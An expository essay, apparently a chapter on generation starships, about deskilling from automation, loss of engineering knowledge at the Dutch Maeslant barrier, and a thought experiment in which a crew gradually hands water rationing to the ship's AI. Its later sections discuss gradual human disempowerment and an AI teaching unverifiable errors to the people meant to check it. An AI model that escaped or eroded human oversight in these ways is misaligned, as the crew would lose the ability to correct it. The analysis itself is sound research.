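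Partial automation could be harder to use than none. When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds while steering by hand with the flight director on, but only two with it off. Casner and colleagues suggest that this busy phase of flight was more likely to overwhelm the pilots' skills.

The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route. They used radio beacons and charts instead, a method none of them still practised.

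| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to the assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without any of these errors. Most of the pilots still knew how to operate the equipment, but the serious errors came when they did not keep checking where they were and what had to happen next. Four pilots read an altitude on the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it.

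Casner and colleagues also switched off the warning system and made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. When the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until a stall warning went off. Half the pilots got four to 13 stall warnings.

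Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study with a similar result. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them from flying for four months. The pilots' instrument reading and control skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of a flight deteriorated significantly.

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Thoughts unrelated to the flight took up 20% of the time on autopilot and about 7% when pilots flew with neither the autopilot nor the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that the weaker pilots may have got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated. But the correlation can't establish this, because easily distracted pilots might already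 have been worse navigators.

The study has no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so it can't show how much skill each had lost. The conditions were also harsher than on a real flight, where the warning system would normally work and the copilot would speak up. But if the same pattern holds on a spacecraft, an officer who is out of practice could still turn the scrubber's valve by hand but struggle to work out which bed was failing, and a weekly test of the override handle would not reveal this.

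### Doctors who work with AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for similar losses among doctors in Poland after the introduction of an AI system. The doctors performed colonoscopies, using a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marked possible growths on the screen. The researchers examined how well the doctors did on days when the AI was off.

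A study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four clinics introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed the examinations in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The proportion of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

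The comparison was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The clinics did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have hurried because of the extra work, but there were no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their searching. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, so part of the drop could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused deskilling.

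Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who got used to the AI became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when using AI. A lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

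A longer study in Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers examinations from January 2021 to December 2023 at one centre, where half the examination rooms had AI. It compares 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived continued to improve in their unaided work. Those who had found fewer showed no significant change without AI, although they did better with it.

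The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal. The study lasted much longer than the Polish one and, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), covered 53 doctors. But neither study assigned patients at random, and this one took place at a single centre.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the centres and doctors differed. In both studies, doctors still did about half the examinations without AI after it was introduced, so they kept practising unaided. The Polish study included only experienced doctors, and the Japanese one excluded examinations by novices. Neither study can show what happens to a doctor who always has AI, or to a student who learns the job with it.

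### Taking over a landing

Spacecraft pilots have an extra difficulty because the body adapts to weightlessness. Astronauts who return after months in orbit are often dizzy and unsteady, and moving their heads can give them a false sense of motion. A pilot who took over a landing on Mars would feel her own weight for the first time in months while flying a craft she might have handled only in a simulator.

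Apollo 11 is the best-known case of an astronaut overriding an automated landing. In July 1969 the computer was steering the lander towards a crater surrounded by boulders when Neil Armstrong took over and flew on to clearer ground. The computer's software still turned his commands into thruster firings. Armstrong had practised intensively and had left Earth only four days earlier, so his success is weak evidence that a pilot could do the same after a voyage of six months or more.

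If a pilot flies worse after a long space mission, the cause could be weightlessness, lack of practice or tiredness. A fair test would need a comparison group on Earth that went without practice for just as long. The cause matters because a simulator on board could keep a pilot in practice but could not reproduce the return to gravity.

### When automation is still worth having

People may still do better with automation than without it. Bainbridge accepts that some failures, such as certain faults in a nuclear reactor, happen within seconds and need a reliable automatic response. AI assistance can also help enough to outweigh some loss of unaided skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points.

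The colonoscopy figures allow a rough comparison of the benefit and the loss. Suppose that AI is unavailable for a fraction *f* of examinations. The average detection rate is then

average rate = (1 − *f*) × rate with AI + *f* × unaided rate

If AI did lower doctors' unaided rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, the average would stay above 28.4% only if doctors did well enough with AI, and the evidence on that is unclear.

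| Assumed rate with AI | AI raises the average if it is unavailable for less than |
|---|---|
| 36.5%, which is 8.1 points above the original rate | 57% of examinations |
| 30.5%, which is 8.1 points above the reduced rate | 26% of examinations |
| 25.3%, the rate with AI in the Polish clinics | no amount of time; the average is always lower |

The middle row matters because the trials compared AI with unaided doctors at the time. If those doctors had already become worse at working alone, the trials would have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility. The last row is uncertain too, since the rate with AI did not differ significantly from the rate before AI was introduced.

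Average performance is also a poor guide for equipment that keeps people alive. An air system that works 99.9% of the time can still kill everyone aboard if nobody can run it during the remaining 0.1%. A crew might reasonably accept slightly worse average performance for a better chance of surviving a failure.

No one knows how well skills hold up over decades. The older pilot experiment covered four months without flying, the Polish study about six months in all and the Japanese study three years. Casner's pilots had spent 73% of their flying hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, but they had all learned to fly by hand first. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer apply if airlines reduce that basic training. The first crew of a generation ship could get such training on Earth, but people born aboard might never run the air system by hand unless someone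 required them to learn.

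## How knowledge of a system is lost between generations

People born on a generation ship would have to learn its machinery from the people and records already aboard. An officer who is out of practice can retrain under a colleague, but not once everyone who knows the job has died. Engineers use the term *knowledge continuity* for preserving the knowledge needed to run and repair a system as its staff change.

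### Why manuals and archives fall short

A ship could carry every drawing, manual and calculation its builders produced and still lack some of what they knew. Kamps, van den Boomen and colleagues (2024) studied the engineers who look after storm surge barriers in the Netherlands. Their paper, *Intergenerational transfer of engineering expertise*, distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, from *tacit knowledge*, which people build up through experience and find hard to express. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, treated the two as ends of a continuous scale.

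In the imaginary cabin, a technician who has rebuilt the scrubber twenty times might tell from the sound of the valve motor that a seal will soon fail. She can write "listen to the motor" in the manual, but that won't help a reader who has never heard that sound. Her apprentice learns it by rebuilding the scrubber while she watches, corrects him and explains what she noticed. This kind of mentoring requires time on the real task, with reflection and feedback.

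Automation can remove the tasks that apprentices learn on. Kamps and colleagues cite Matt Beane's 2019 study of surgeons training on robots. In ordinary surgery, a trainee can start with a low-risk part, such as the stitches. The robotic procedure had no such part, so trainees could not contribute early and learned less. A ship's system that did all the simple maintenance might have the same effect on young technicians.

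Archives also have gaps that nobody notices until someone needs the missing information. Years after engineers built the Maeslant barrier, near Rotterdam, their successors went back to the design and found the calculations well documented but some of the assumptions behind them unclear. The designers had relied on judgement they hadn't written down, and reconstructing it took great effort. The archives also lack the information needed to assess the barriers' cyber security, because this was not a major concern when they were built.

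A complete archive can still be too large to use. More than 25 years after the Maeslant barrier was completed, its few remaining designers still guide people through its documents. They know which report matters and where to find it, and that knowledge is largely tacit.

### Henrich's model of skill loss

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a mathematical model to argue that a community needs a certain number of learners to keep a difficult skill. In the model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person from the previous generation. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

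Henrich starts from the Price equation, a general statement about how an average changes in any evolving population:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*, *z*) + E(*f*Δ*z*)

Here Δ*z̄* is the change in average skill, and *f* is the relative attention that learners give to each person. The first term, a covariance, measures how much average skill rises because learners choose skilled people to copy. The second is the average change in skill during copying, which is usually a loss.

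To bring in population size, Henrich assumes that the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the side of high skill. The most common result is a distance α below the person copied, and β measures how widely the results vary. The best of *N* results from such a curve lies, on average, β(0.577 + ln *N*) above the peak. The change in skill per generation is therefore

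Δ*z̄* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

In words, the change in skill equals the usual loss in copying, offset by the advantage of having *N* learners from whom the best can emerge. That advantage grows with the natural logarithm of *N*, as it also does in *Explaining the Prevalence, Scaling and Variance of Urban Phenomena* (2016), which restates the model. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can hold the skill steady:

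*N*\* = e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>

The ratio α/β is high for a skill that learners usually copy badly and rarely improve on. The values in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured the ratio for running a fusion reactor.

| α/β | Smallest number of learners that keeps the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A group of 1,000 learners would get better at the first two skills and slowly worse at the third. *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, which on a ship could be much smaller than the number aboard. If only 50 people ever study the reactor, *N* is 50 even on a ship of 10,000. Henrich (2006) later explained that by "skill" he also meant knowledge, so the model can reasonably cover running a machine as well as making a tool.

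### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich's example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. At Rocky Cape, a Tasmanian site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich argues that isolation left too few learners to maintain the harder skills, while simpler stoneworking survived and even improved slightly.

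Critics dispute both the archaeology and the model. Fish bones also vanish from Tasmanian sites, which Henrich took as a sign that people had stopped fishing, but one archaeologist has argued that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that his argument does not depend on fishing. According to a later review, described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanian technology did not become simpler overall, because the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but then made more complex things, including canoes and clothes.

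*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* summarises two other objections: some small populations maintain highly complex technologies, and the effect of population size shrinks under more realistic assumptions. One of the less realistic assumptions, as *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* explains, is a long tail of exceptional learners. With an ordinary bell curve, the skill of the best of *N* learners rises more slowly as *N* grows. Another is that learners strongly prefer the most skilled teachers, when in reality they may copy at random or follow social cues.

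Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. An analysis of hunter-gatherers found no such link. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, volunteers made paper planes over several experimental "generations". The planes flew further over time when each person learned from one earlier maker, but not when they had two or four to learn from, possibly because the extra examples overloaded their memory. Henrich's model therefore plausibly explains how copying errors could build up in a small group, but we can't use it to estimate how many engineers a ship needs.

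In 2012, Hein and colleagues hypothesised that a longer voyage needs a larger population to sustain the required skills. In their 2020 review, they call the population needed to pass on knowledge "unknown", and they base their population figures mainly on genetics and demography. A ship of 1,000 people could therefore be large enough to avoid inbreeding but too small to preserve its engineering skills. They also rank world ships fourth out of five types of interstellar travel for knowledge transfer. Sleeper ships, whose crews would hibernate on the way, tie for first because the people who learned the job on Earth would still be alive at the destination.

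In Henrich's model, a population above the threshold keeps a skill no matter how long the voyage lasts. Chance matters more when only a few people hold the skill, and then the length of the voyage matters too.

### How many people should hold a skill

Suppose that *k* people can rebuild the scrubber by hand. Each tries to train one successor and succeeds with probability *q*. The ship loses the skill in that generation only if all of them fail:

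chance of loss in one generation = (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

chance of loss over *n* generations = 1 − [1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>]<sup>*n*</sup>

If three people know a job and each has an 80% chance of training a successor, the risk of losing that knowledge in one generation is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Over a 400-year voyage, which lasts about 16 generations of 25 years, the risk reaches about 12%. If the machine does most of the work and apprentices get so little practice that only half of them learn the job, the risk rises to 12.5% per generation and about 88% for the voyage.

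| People who hold the skill | Chance of loss over 16 generations if *q* = 0.8 | If *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 99% |
| 3 | 12% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 1.6% |

The values of *q* are invented, though researchers use similar quantities. For example, *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process* (2025) describes a model in which a learner picks up each of a role model's traits with a fixed probability.

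The calculation assumes that the community restores the number of holders to *k* in every generation, which requires keeping count of who can do what and training replacements promptly. If only one of three apprentices succeeds, she has to train others until there are three holders again. Without this, a line of teacher and pupil that ended would never be replaced, and the chance of losing the skill over 16 generations with *q* = 0.8 would be 92% instead of 12%.

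The calculation also assumes that apprentices fail independently of one another, but an epidemic might kill all the teachers, or a council might close the workshop to save power. A 1% chance of such an event in each generation would alone create a 15% risk of losing the skill over the voyage, however many people hold it. The calculation also treats a skill as either present or absent, but real skills can decline for decades before anyone notices.

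When the risk is small, it is roughly *n*(1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *q* = 0.5, one extra holder offsets a doubling of the voyage's length. Under these assumptions, Hein and colleagues' hypothesis is therefore right in direction, but the effect is modest. A 1,600-year voyage requires only two more people per skill than a 400-year voyage for the same risk. The number of separate skills could matter far more. A thousand specialist skills with ten holders each would require 10,000 specialists, unless people learned several skills each.

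### A storm barrier that closes itself

The closest working parallel is the Maeslant barrier, which stands in the waterway between Rotterdam's port and the North Sea and protects about two million people. The barrier is automated, and Dutch engineers have been trying since 1997 to keep the knowledge behind it. It has two floating gates, each 210 metres wide and 22 metres high, which normally sit in docks on opposite banks. To close the barrier, the control system floods the docks, opens their doors, pushes the gates into the channel and fills them with water until they sink.

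The designers gave control of the barrier to a computer system called BOS, short for the Dutch for "decision and support system", which decides when to open and close the barrier and can do both without human intervention (Wijbrans, Buve and colleagues, 2008, *Software Engineering with Formal Methods*). The case for automation is that software would be more reliable, because the barrier rarely closes and human operators would be out of practice at the long series of steps required in a storm. However, an error in the software could leave the barrier open during a flood, so BOS has to meet the highest safety level in the international standard for such systems.

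According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by the Dutch public works agency Rijkswaterstaat, the barrier closes if the forecast water level exceeds 3 metres above the Dutch reference level (roughly the average level of the North Sea) at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht. The timing is more complicated because closing the gates traps river water behind them. If the Rhine is carrying a lot of water, BOS delays closing until the tide turns.

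The barrier first closed in 2007. In principle it needs no human help, but whenever the agency expects flooding, a team watches the automatic process and steps in if necessary.

The barrier's estimated reliability also depends on people. The standard allows it to fail to close on no more than one in 100 requests. Waasdorp's (2025) master's thesis, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, describes how Rijkswaterstaat calculates the risk of failure. Analysts first work out which combinations of faults would stop the barrier from closing, then reduce the estimated risk wherever a person could fix the fault. Waasdorp calls these human actions critical to meeting the standard, but lists their unverified reliability among the gaps in the analysis. He estimates that such gaps could raise the calculated risk tenfold or cut it by up to half.

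Waasdorp quotes the agency's own 2022 assessment, which concluded that nobody could independently verify the calculation because its assumptions, data and methods were not transparent enough. He also found that the calculation used an outdated method to estimate software reliability. An organisation can therefore keep a system working and still lose the ability to show how reliable it is.

### Going back to the software of the 1990s

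The developers of BOS used *formal methods*, which describe software in mathematical notation so that people can check its behaviour rigorously. They used a language called Z to specify what the system should do and another, Promela, to model its communications. A program called Spin can check Promela models. Programmers then wrote the code in C++, using the Z specification as a guide.

These specifications are about as explicit as knowledge can get, and they still caused trouble later. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study that found discrepancies between the code and the Z specification of the component that detects excessive water levels. By 2022 fewer people in industry knew Z and Spin, and Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2022) reported in *Lessons learned in the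 application of formal methods* that maintaining the old specifications had become cumbersome. They tried a different formal method as a possible replacement.

The specifications survived intact, but fewer people could read and update them. A starship could face the same problem with any notation, programming language or drafting convention that its builders took for granted.

### Experts without successors

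Kamps and colleagues interviewed ten current and former professionals at the Dutch storm surge barriers to find out why earlier efforts to pass on knowledge had disappointed. They also visited barriers, read policy documents going back to 1983 and held 16 follow-up meetings. All the participants agreed that the current engineering advisers knew less than the retired experts.

Knowledge was lost mainly because the jobs that need it in depth come many years apart. The control system needs replacing every 10 to 15 years, and mechanical and hydraulic parts every 25 to 35. An engineer now stays at a barrier for about seven years on average, so the people who replace a system have often never worked with those who designed it.

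These jobs also require an understanding of the whole barrier. The speed and order in which the pumps, valves and motors run affect the forces on the steel structure and its foundations. A programmer who changes the control software without knowing this could damage the barrier with code that looks correct. Kamps likewise finds in *Knowledge Continuity Aspects in Designs and Contracts of Dutch Storm Surge Barriers* that interdependent parts add most to the complexity of the control systems. The same firms designed and built the Maeslant barrier under a single contract. This type of contract does not naturally encourage firms to think about later generations of engineers.

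When the first technical problems appeared, Rijkswaterstaat rehired some of the original experts and set up apprenticeships with them. Most of the first group of apprentices left for management posts or other employers. A later group learned a lot but did not reach the designers' level, because most of the relevant problems never came up during their training. Retired engineers believed that their former apprentices had since forgotten much of what they had learned.

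Army surgeons have a similar difficulty. Kamps and colleagues cite research showing that British military surgery improved during wars and that the medical services tended to become less capable in peacetime, when surgeons saw few gunshot wounds.

The study records only the opinions of a small group, without testing the engineers, and retired experts may overrate how much they knew compared with their successors. No closure has failed since the first barrier opened in 1958. So far, the loss of expertise has led to postponed maintenance and dependence on outside specialists. Teams from several organisations have solved the hardest problems, but one team broke up after a project to deal with erosion at another barrier, and its knowledge went unused.

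### Rebuilding knowledge before it is needed

Under Rijkswaterstaat's 2018 strategy, at least two reliable partner organisations, or at least two of the agency's own engineers, should hold each important area of knowledge. Kamps, van den Boomen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Research for Knowledge Continuity*, question whether the agency should aim to keep all knowledge at a constant level. It has planned upgrades over the next thirty years, so it knows roughly when it will need each kind of expertise. It could accept some loss between upgrades and rebuild the knowledge before it is needed.

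Research projects are one way for a new generation to learn an old system. A doctoral student with a question to answer has a reason to read documents that nobody has opened for decades. Interviews with 14 researchers, supervisors and managers suggest that the projects produce people with deep technical knowledge, most of which is not in their reports. The researchers wanted to stay and apply what they had found, but there were few jobs for them. Another risk identified in the study is that AI may take over entry-level work and leave fewer chances to learn on the job.

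A ship's crew could use the same approach for scheduled work, such as replacing a reactor part every thirty years, but it would not help if the part failed without warning and the crew had a week to respond.

The 2025 formal model by Beers and colleagues is an example of rebuilding knowledge of a system. It describes BesW, which receives orders from BOS and runs the barrier's pumps, valves and doors. They worked from the agency's authoritative design document, 15,000 lines of low-level control code that were hard to follow and that nobody had formally checked. They turned it into a model of about 5,000 lines with roughly 500 trillion possible states.

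The team found at least one fault in the old design, which could switch on more pumps than the electricity supply allowed if some broke down. They then used a computer to check 40 statements about how the system should behave, each in less than 40 minutes.

- 36 statements were true at once.
- Three became true after the team reworded them. Experts had deliberately made one of these false, to see whether the method would catch the error.
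- The last was false. It described a function from an earlier specification that engineers had since abandoned.

The model leaves out some combinations of failures. It also leaves out the messages that the system sends to its operators, so it cannot show whether they would understand what the barrier was doing. The team had to consult leading experts on the barrier to learn which statements were worth checking. The team names education as the biggest obstacle to wider use, because few barrier engineers know the method. Unless more of them learn it, the new model could become as hard to maintain as the old Z specification.

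The computer scientist Jan Friso Groote's work on the Maeslant barrier suggests how much continuity can depend on individuals. In April 2006 he co-wrote an article, cited by Wijbrans and colleagues, on how reliable the barrier was. Nineteen years later he helped build the new model.

### How a ship would differ from the barrier

The barrier's managers can hire new people, bring back retired ones and call in firms that work on similar problems elsewhere. A ship's crew could do none of these things. Sweden keeps its military surgeons in practice by sending them to South Africa, where gunshot wounds are more common, but a starship has nowhere to send its engineers. Advice from Earth would take years to arrive, and after a few centuries the people there might no longer understand the ship's technology either.

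In other respects, a ship's crew would find it easier to keep knowledge of their systems. The air system would run every day, whereas a storm barrier can go years without being needed, so apprentices would have plenty of real work to learn on if the crew chose to do it by hand. Engineers could stay in the same job for forty years. Rare jobs, such as restarting a reactor or preparing to slow down at the destination, would pose a problem more like the barrier's, and some might come up only once in the voyage.

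The barrier is also less than thirty years old. It has barely gone through one change of generation, and some of its designers are still alive to answer questions, so any conclusion drawn from it about later generations is guesswork.

### Forgetful crews in fiction

Fiction writers have imagined how the process might end. In Don Wilcox's "The Voyage That Lasted 600 Years" (1940), one man hibernates and wakes every century to keep the ship's traditions alive, but each time he finds that his fellow travellers have drifted further from them. The crew in Robert Heinlein's "Universe" (1941) believe that the ship is the whole universe. They still have their ancestors' physics books, but read the law of gravitation as an allegory about love. In Brian Aldiss's *Non-Stop* (1958), tribes live among overgrown plants in the corridors, and most of them do not know that they are on a ship.

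These stories are thought experiments and provide no evidence that a crew would forget so much. But Heinlein's illustrates a real weakness of archives, since people can preserve a text for centuries after losing the practice that gave it meaning.

### AI as archive and teacher

An AI aboard the ship could solve several of these problems. Like the retired barrier designers, it could guide people to the right document and explain how one part affects another. The builders could spend years before launch telling it why they had made each choice, including the ones that seemed too obvious to write down, and it would still be there after they had all died.

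It could also give apprentices practice at rare tasks. Kamps and colleagues recommend using *digital twins*, simulations that mirror a real barrier, to train people for emergencies and to organise the barrier's documents. A ship's apprentice could restart a simulated reactor fifty times before anyone had to restart the real one. Good training of this kind would raise *q* in the calculation above, perhaps by enough to make up for the practice lost to automation.

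Apprentices taught by the AI would have no independent way to check what they learned. Suppose a damaged record leads the AI to teach that a scrubber bed is safe up to 90°C, when the true limit is 70°C. Three apprentices learn the wrong figure and pass the AI's exam. When they compare notes they all agree, just as the displays on the Royal Majesty agreed because they shared one faulty source. The ship appears to have three holders of the skill, but for checking the figure they amount to one. This could happen without any bad intent on the AI's part. If the AI also helps to govern the ship, as in the Chrysalis design, it would be training the people who are supposed to judge its work.

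People can check some lessons by running tests on the ship. For example, they could warm a spare carbon dioxide absorber bed and measure when it stops absorbing the gas. Other tests would be too dangerous, such as draining all the coolant from the reactor to see what happens. The barrier engineers face the same limit, because trying a new solution could make the barrier less reliable.

A second archive, on paper or in a form the AI cannot alter, would help as long as people could understand it without asking the AI. The decline of Z suggests that people would need to teach this skill regularly. A second AI might catch some errors, but it could repeat the first AI's mistakes if it had learned from the same records.

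People could also plant errors to see whether the AI caught them, as the barrier experts did with their deliberately false statement. That works only if the examiner knows the right answer from a source other than the AI. The first crew would know it from their training on Earth, but their great-grandchildren might have learned everything they knew about the reactor from the AI they were testing.

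## How decisions pass from the crew to the ship's system

A crew can hand decisions over to the ship's system through a series of sensible votes, without anyone seizing power. Rusty skills and missing knowledge then make those decisions hard to take back.

### Four ways to ration water

In the thought experiment below, a generation ship carries 1,500 people and has a treatment plant that cleans 300 tonnes of water a day. Households use 75 tonnes (50 litres a person), farms use 180 and workshops use 45. Then some filters fail and output drops to 240 tonnes. Closing every workshop would save only 45 of the missing 60 tonnes, so someone has to decide whether people will wash less or the next harvest will be smaller.

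At first an elected council decides how to divide the water. The ship's system reads every meter, forecasts filter wear and crop demand, and recommends a plan. This is level 4 on the automation scale. It would be silly to refuse to read the recommendation, but some council members still work out their own plan first.

After ten years the council reviews its 120 monthly ration orders. It departed from the system's advice in 30 of them, and in 21 of those months the reserve tank ended lower than the system had forecast for its own plan. So the council makes the advice the default. The order form now comes with the system's figures filled in, the council approves it with a single vote (level 5), and a member who wants other figures has to give written reasons. But the council judged its past orders only by how much water was left. In several of those 21 months it had drawn on the reserve on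 purpose, to keep the hospital laundry open or to spare families with babies, and in the review it counted each of these choices as a mistake.

In the second decade the council approves 118 of 120 orders unchanged. During an influenza outbreak it cannot meet for three days, and the ship uses up 180 tonnes of its water reserve while an order waits for approval. Requiring approval now seems to waste water and change nothing, so the council moves to level 6, at which the system announces the rations and applies them after 24 hours unless a member objects. Nobody could tell from the minutes whether members had checked the figures for the 118 orders and agreed with them, or had stopped checking.

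In the third decade nobody objects to anything. Then twice as many filters fail at once, and the ship loses 120 tonnes of reserve during the 24-hour wait. The council abolishes the wait, and the system then sets the rations and reports them afterwards, which is level 7. The council's reasoning resembles the case for letting software close the Maeslant barrier, which is that human operators would be out of practice because they would rarely act.

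### What ten years without a veto prove

The council treated the lack of objections as proof that the system was rationing well. How much it proves depends on whether people were still checking. Suppose the system makes a bad split with probability *e* in any month, and members would notice and object to a bad split with probability *d*. If they never object to a good one, then

chance of no objection in *N* months = (1 − *e* × *d*)<sup>*N*</sup>

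With *e* at 5%, the system makes about six bad splits in ten years. The table gives the chance that the council would still see a record with no bad splits.

| Chance that members catch a bad split | Chance of no objection in 120 months |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 2% | 89% |

If the council checks carefully, ten quiet years are strong evidence that the system errs less often than this, but a council that has stopped checking would probably see ten quiet years even from a bad system. The earlier votes also helped to lower *d*. Requiring written reasons discourages objections, as Sterz and colleagues warned about overseers who must justify each override. Members who only skim a finished form also get no practice at drawing up a plan.

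### Why nobody votes on the whole change

At each vote, the crew compared the proposed rule only with the current one, never with the first. The people voting in the third decade had grown up with arrangements their parents regarded as new.

The comparison also became more lopsided over time, as these invented error rates show.

| Vote | Bad splits by the council alone | Bad splits by the system | Apparent gain |
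|---|---|---|---|
| Make the advice the default (year 10) | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| Act unless someone objects (year 20) | 12% | 5% | 7 points |
| Act and report (year 30) | 25% | 5% | 20 points |

The system never improves in this example, but the case for handing over more decisions grows stronger because the council gets worse at rationing water, partly as a result of its own earlier votes. In year 10, the council could gain one percentage point at the risk of being unable to ration water competently by itself twenty years later. Nobody put that trade-off to the council, which might well have rejected it.

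The crew might also have accepted. Fewer mistakes with the water make the ship safer, and the members may have had better things to do. But the sequence could end in the same place whether or not the crew wanted that outcome. None of the respondents in Anderson's survey wanted AI to make decisions fully autonomously, but people who share that view could still vote for the last step, since it only removes a waiting period that nobody has used in ten years.

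### The argument about gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. It argues that humanity could lose its influence through many small delegations to AI alone, even if no AI plotted against it and AI capabilities never jumped.

The argument starts from why economies and states serve people at all. People partly steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But economies and states also need people. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. A firm that needs workers and customers has to offer something people want, whether or not its managers care about them.

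If AI does the work better or more cheaply, people lose some of this influence. Strikers have less power over an employer who can replace them with software, and people without wages have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say. Losing influence in one area makes losing it elsewhere more likely, because firms that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think it is hard to recognise how much depends on human labour because nobody has seen a society without it.

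Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide even while they depended on human labour. They argue only that this dependence set a limit, since a society that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The GDP measurements show only that today's economy depends on people, and any claim about how an economy would treat people it did not need is a prediction.

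The argument fits a ship quite closely. Suppose the council on the imaginary ship cuts household water too far. If 300 people work on the farms, they can slow down, and the council has to bargain with them before the harvest fails. Once robots tend the crops, people can still vote, but they have no other way to press the council if it ignores the vote. The council loses its hold over the ship's system in the same way. While the system needs technicians to change the filters, the council can refuse to send them, but refusing has no effect once robots change the filters too.

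The crew could lose control over the ship's resources and still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues use *relative disempowerment* for a future in which people remain wealthy but can no longer direct where resources go. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. On the ship, the system could use more water to cool computers, leaving less for growing food.

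Unlike an economy, a ship exists to carry its passengers, so its builders can write the passengers' survival into the system's instructions instead of relying on anyone's need for their labour. Such an instruction might keep everyone supplied with water, but it wouldn't give them a say in decisions such as whether the hospital laundry stays open.

### What would push a lone ship to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures that would lead organisations to hand work and authority to AI. The last column of the table applies each one to a ship travelling alone.

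| Pressure | On Earth | On a lone ship |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that do not | No rival exists |
| Scale | Copying software is cheaper and faster than training experts | Stronger, because the ship cannot recruit from outside |
| Regulation | Employers face labour laws and payroll taxes, while AI faces few equivalents | Depends on the ship's own rules |
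| Expected automation | Firms and individuals stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace | Applies in full, since few people will train for ten years to do what software already does |

Their argument relies heavily on competition to explain why people who see the danger cannot simply refuse. They expect those who resist the pressure to lose out eventually to those who do not. A ship between stars has no rival to overtake it, so its council could keep voting on every ration order for four hundred years and lose only some wasted water.

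Districts within the ship could still become rivals. If one district used software to negotiate for water minute by minute while the others sent a delegate to a weekly meeting, the others might soon want software too. But the whole crew could agree to ban automated negotiation, which is much easier for 1,500 people under one council than for competing states.

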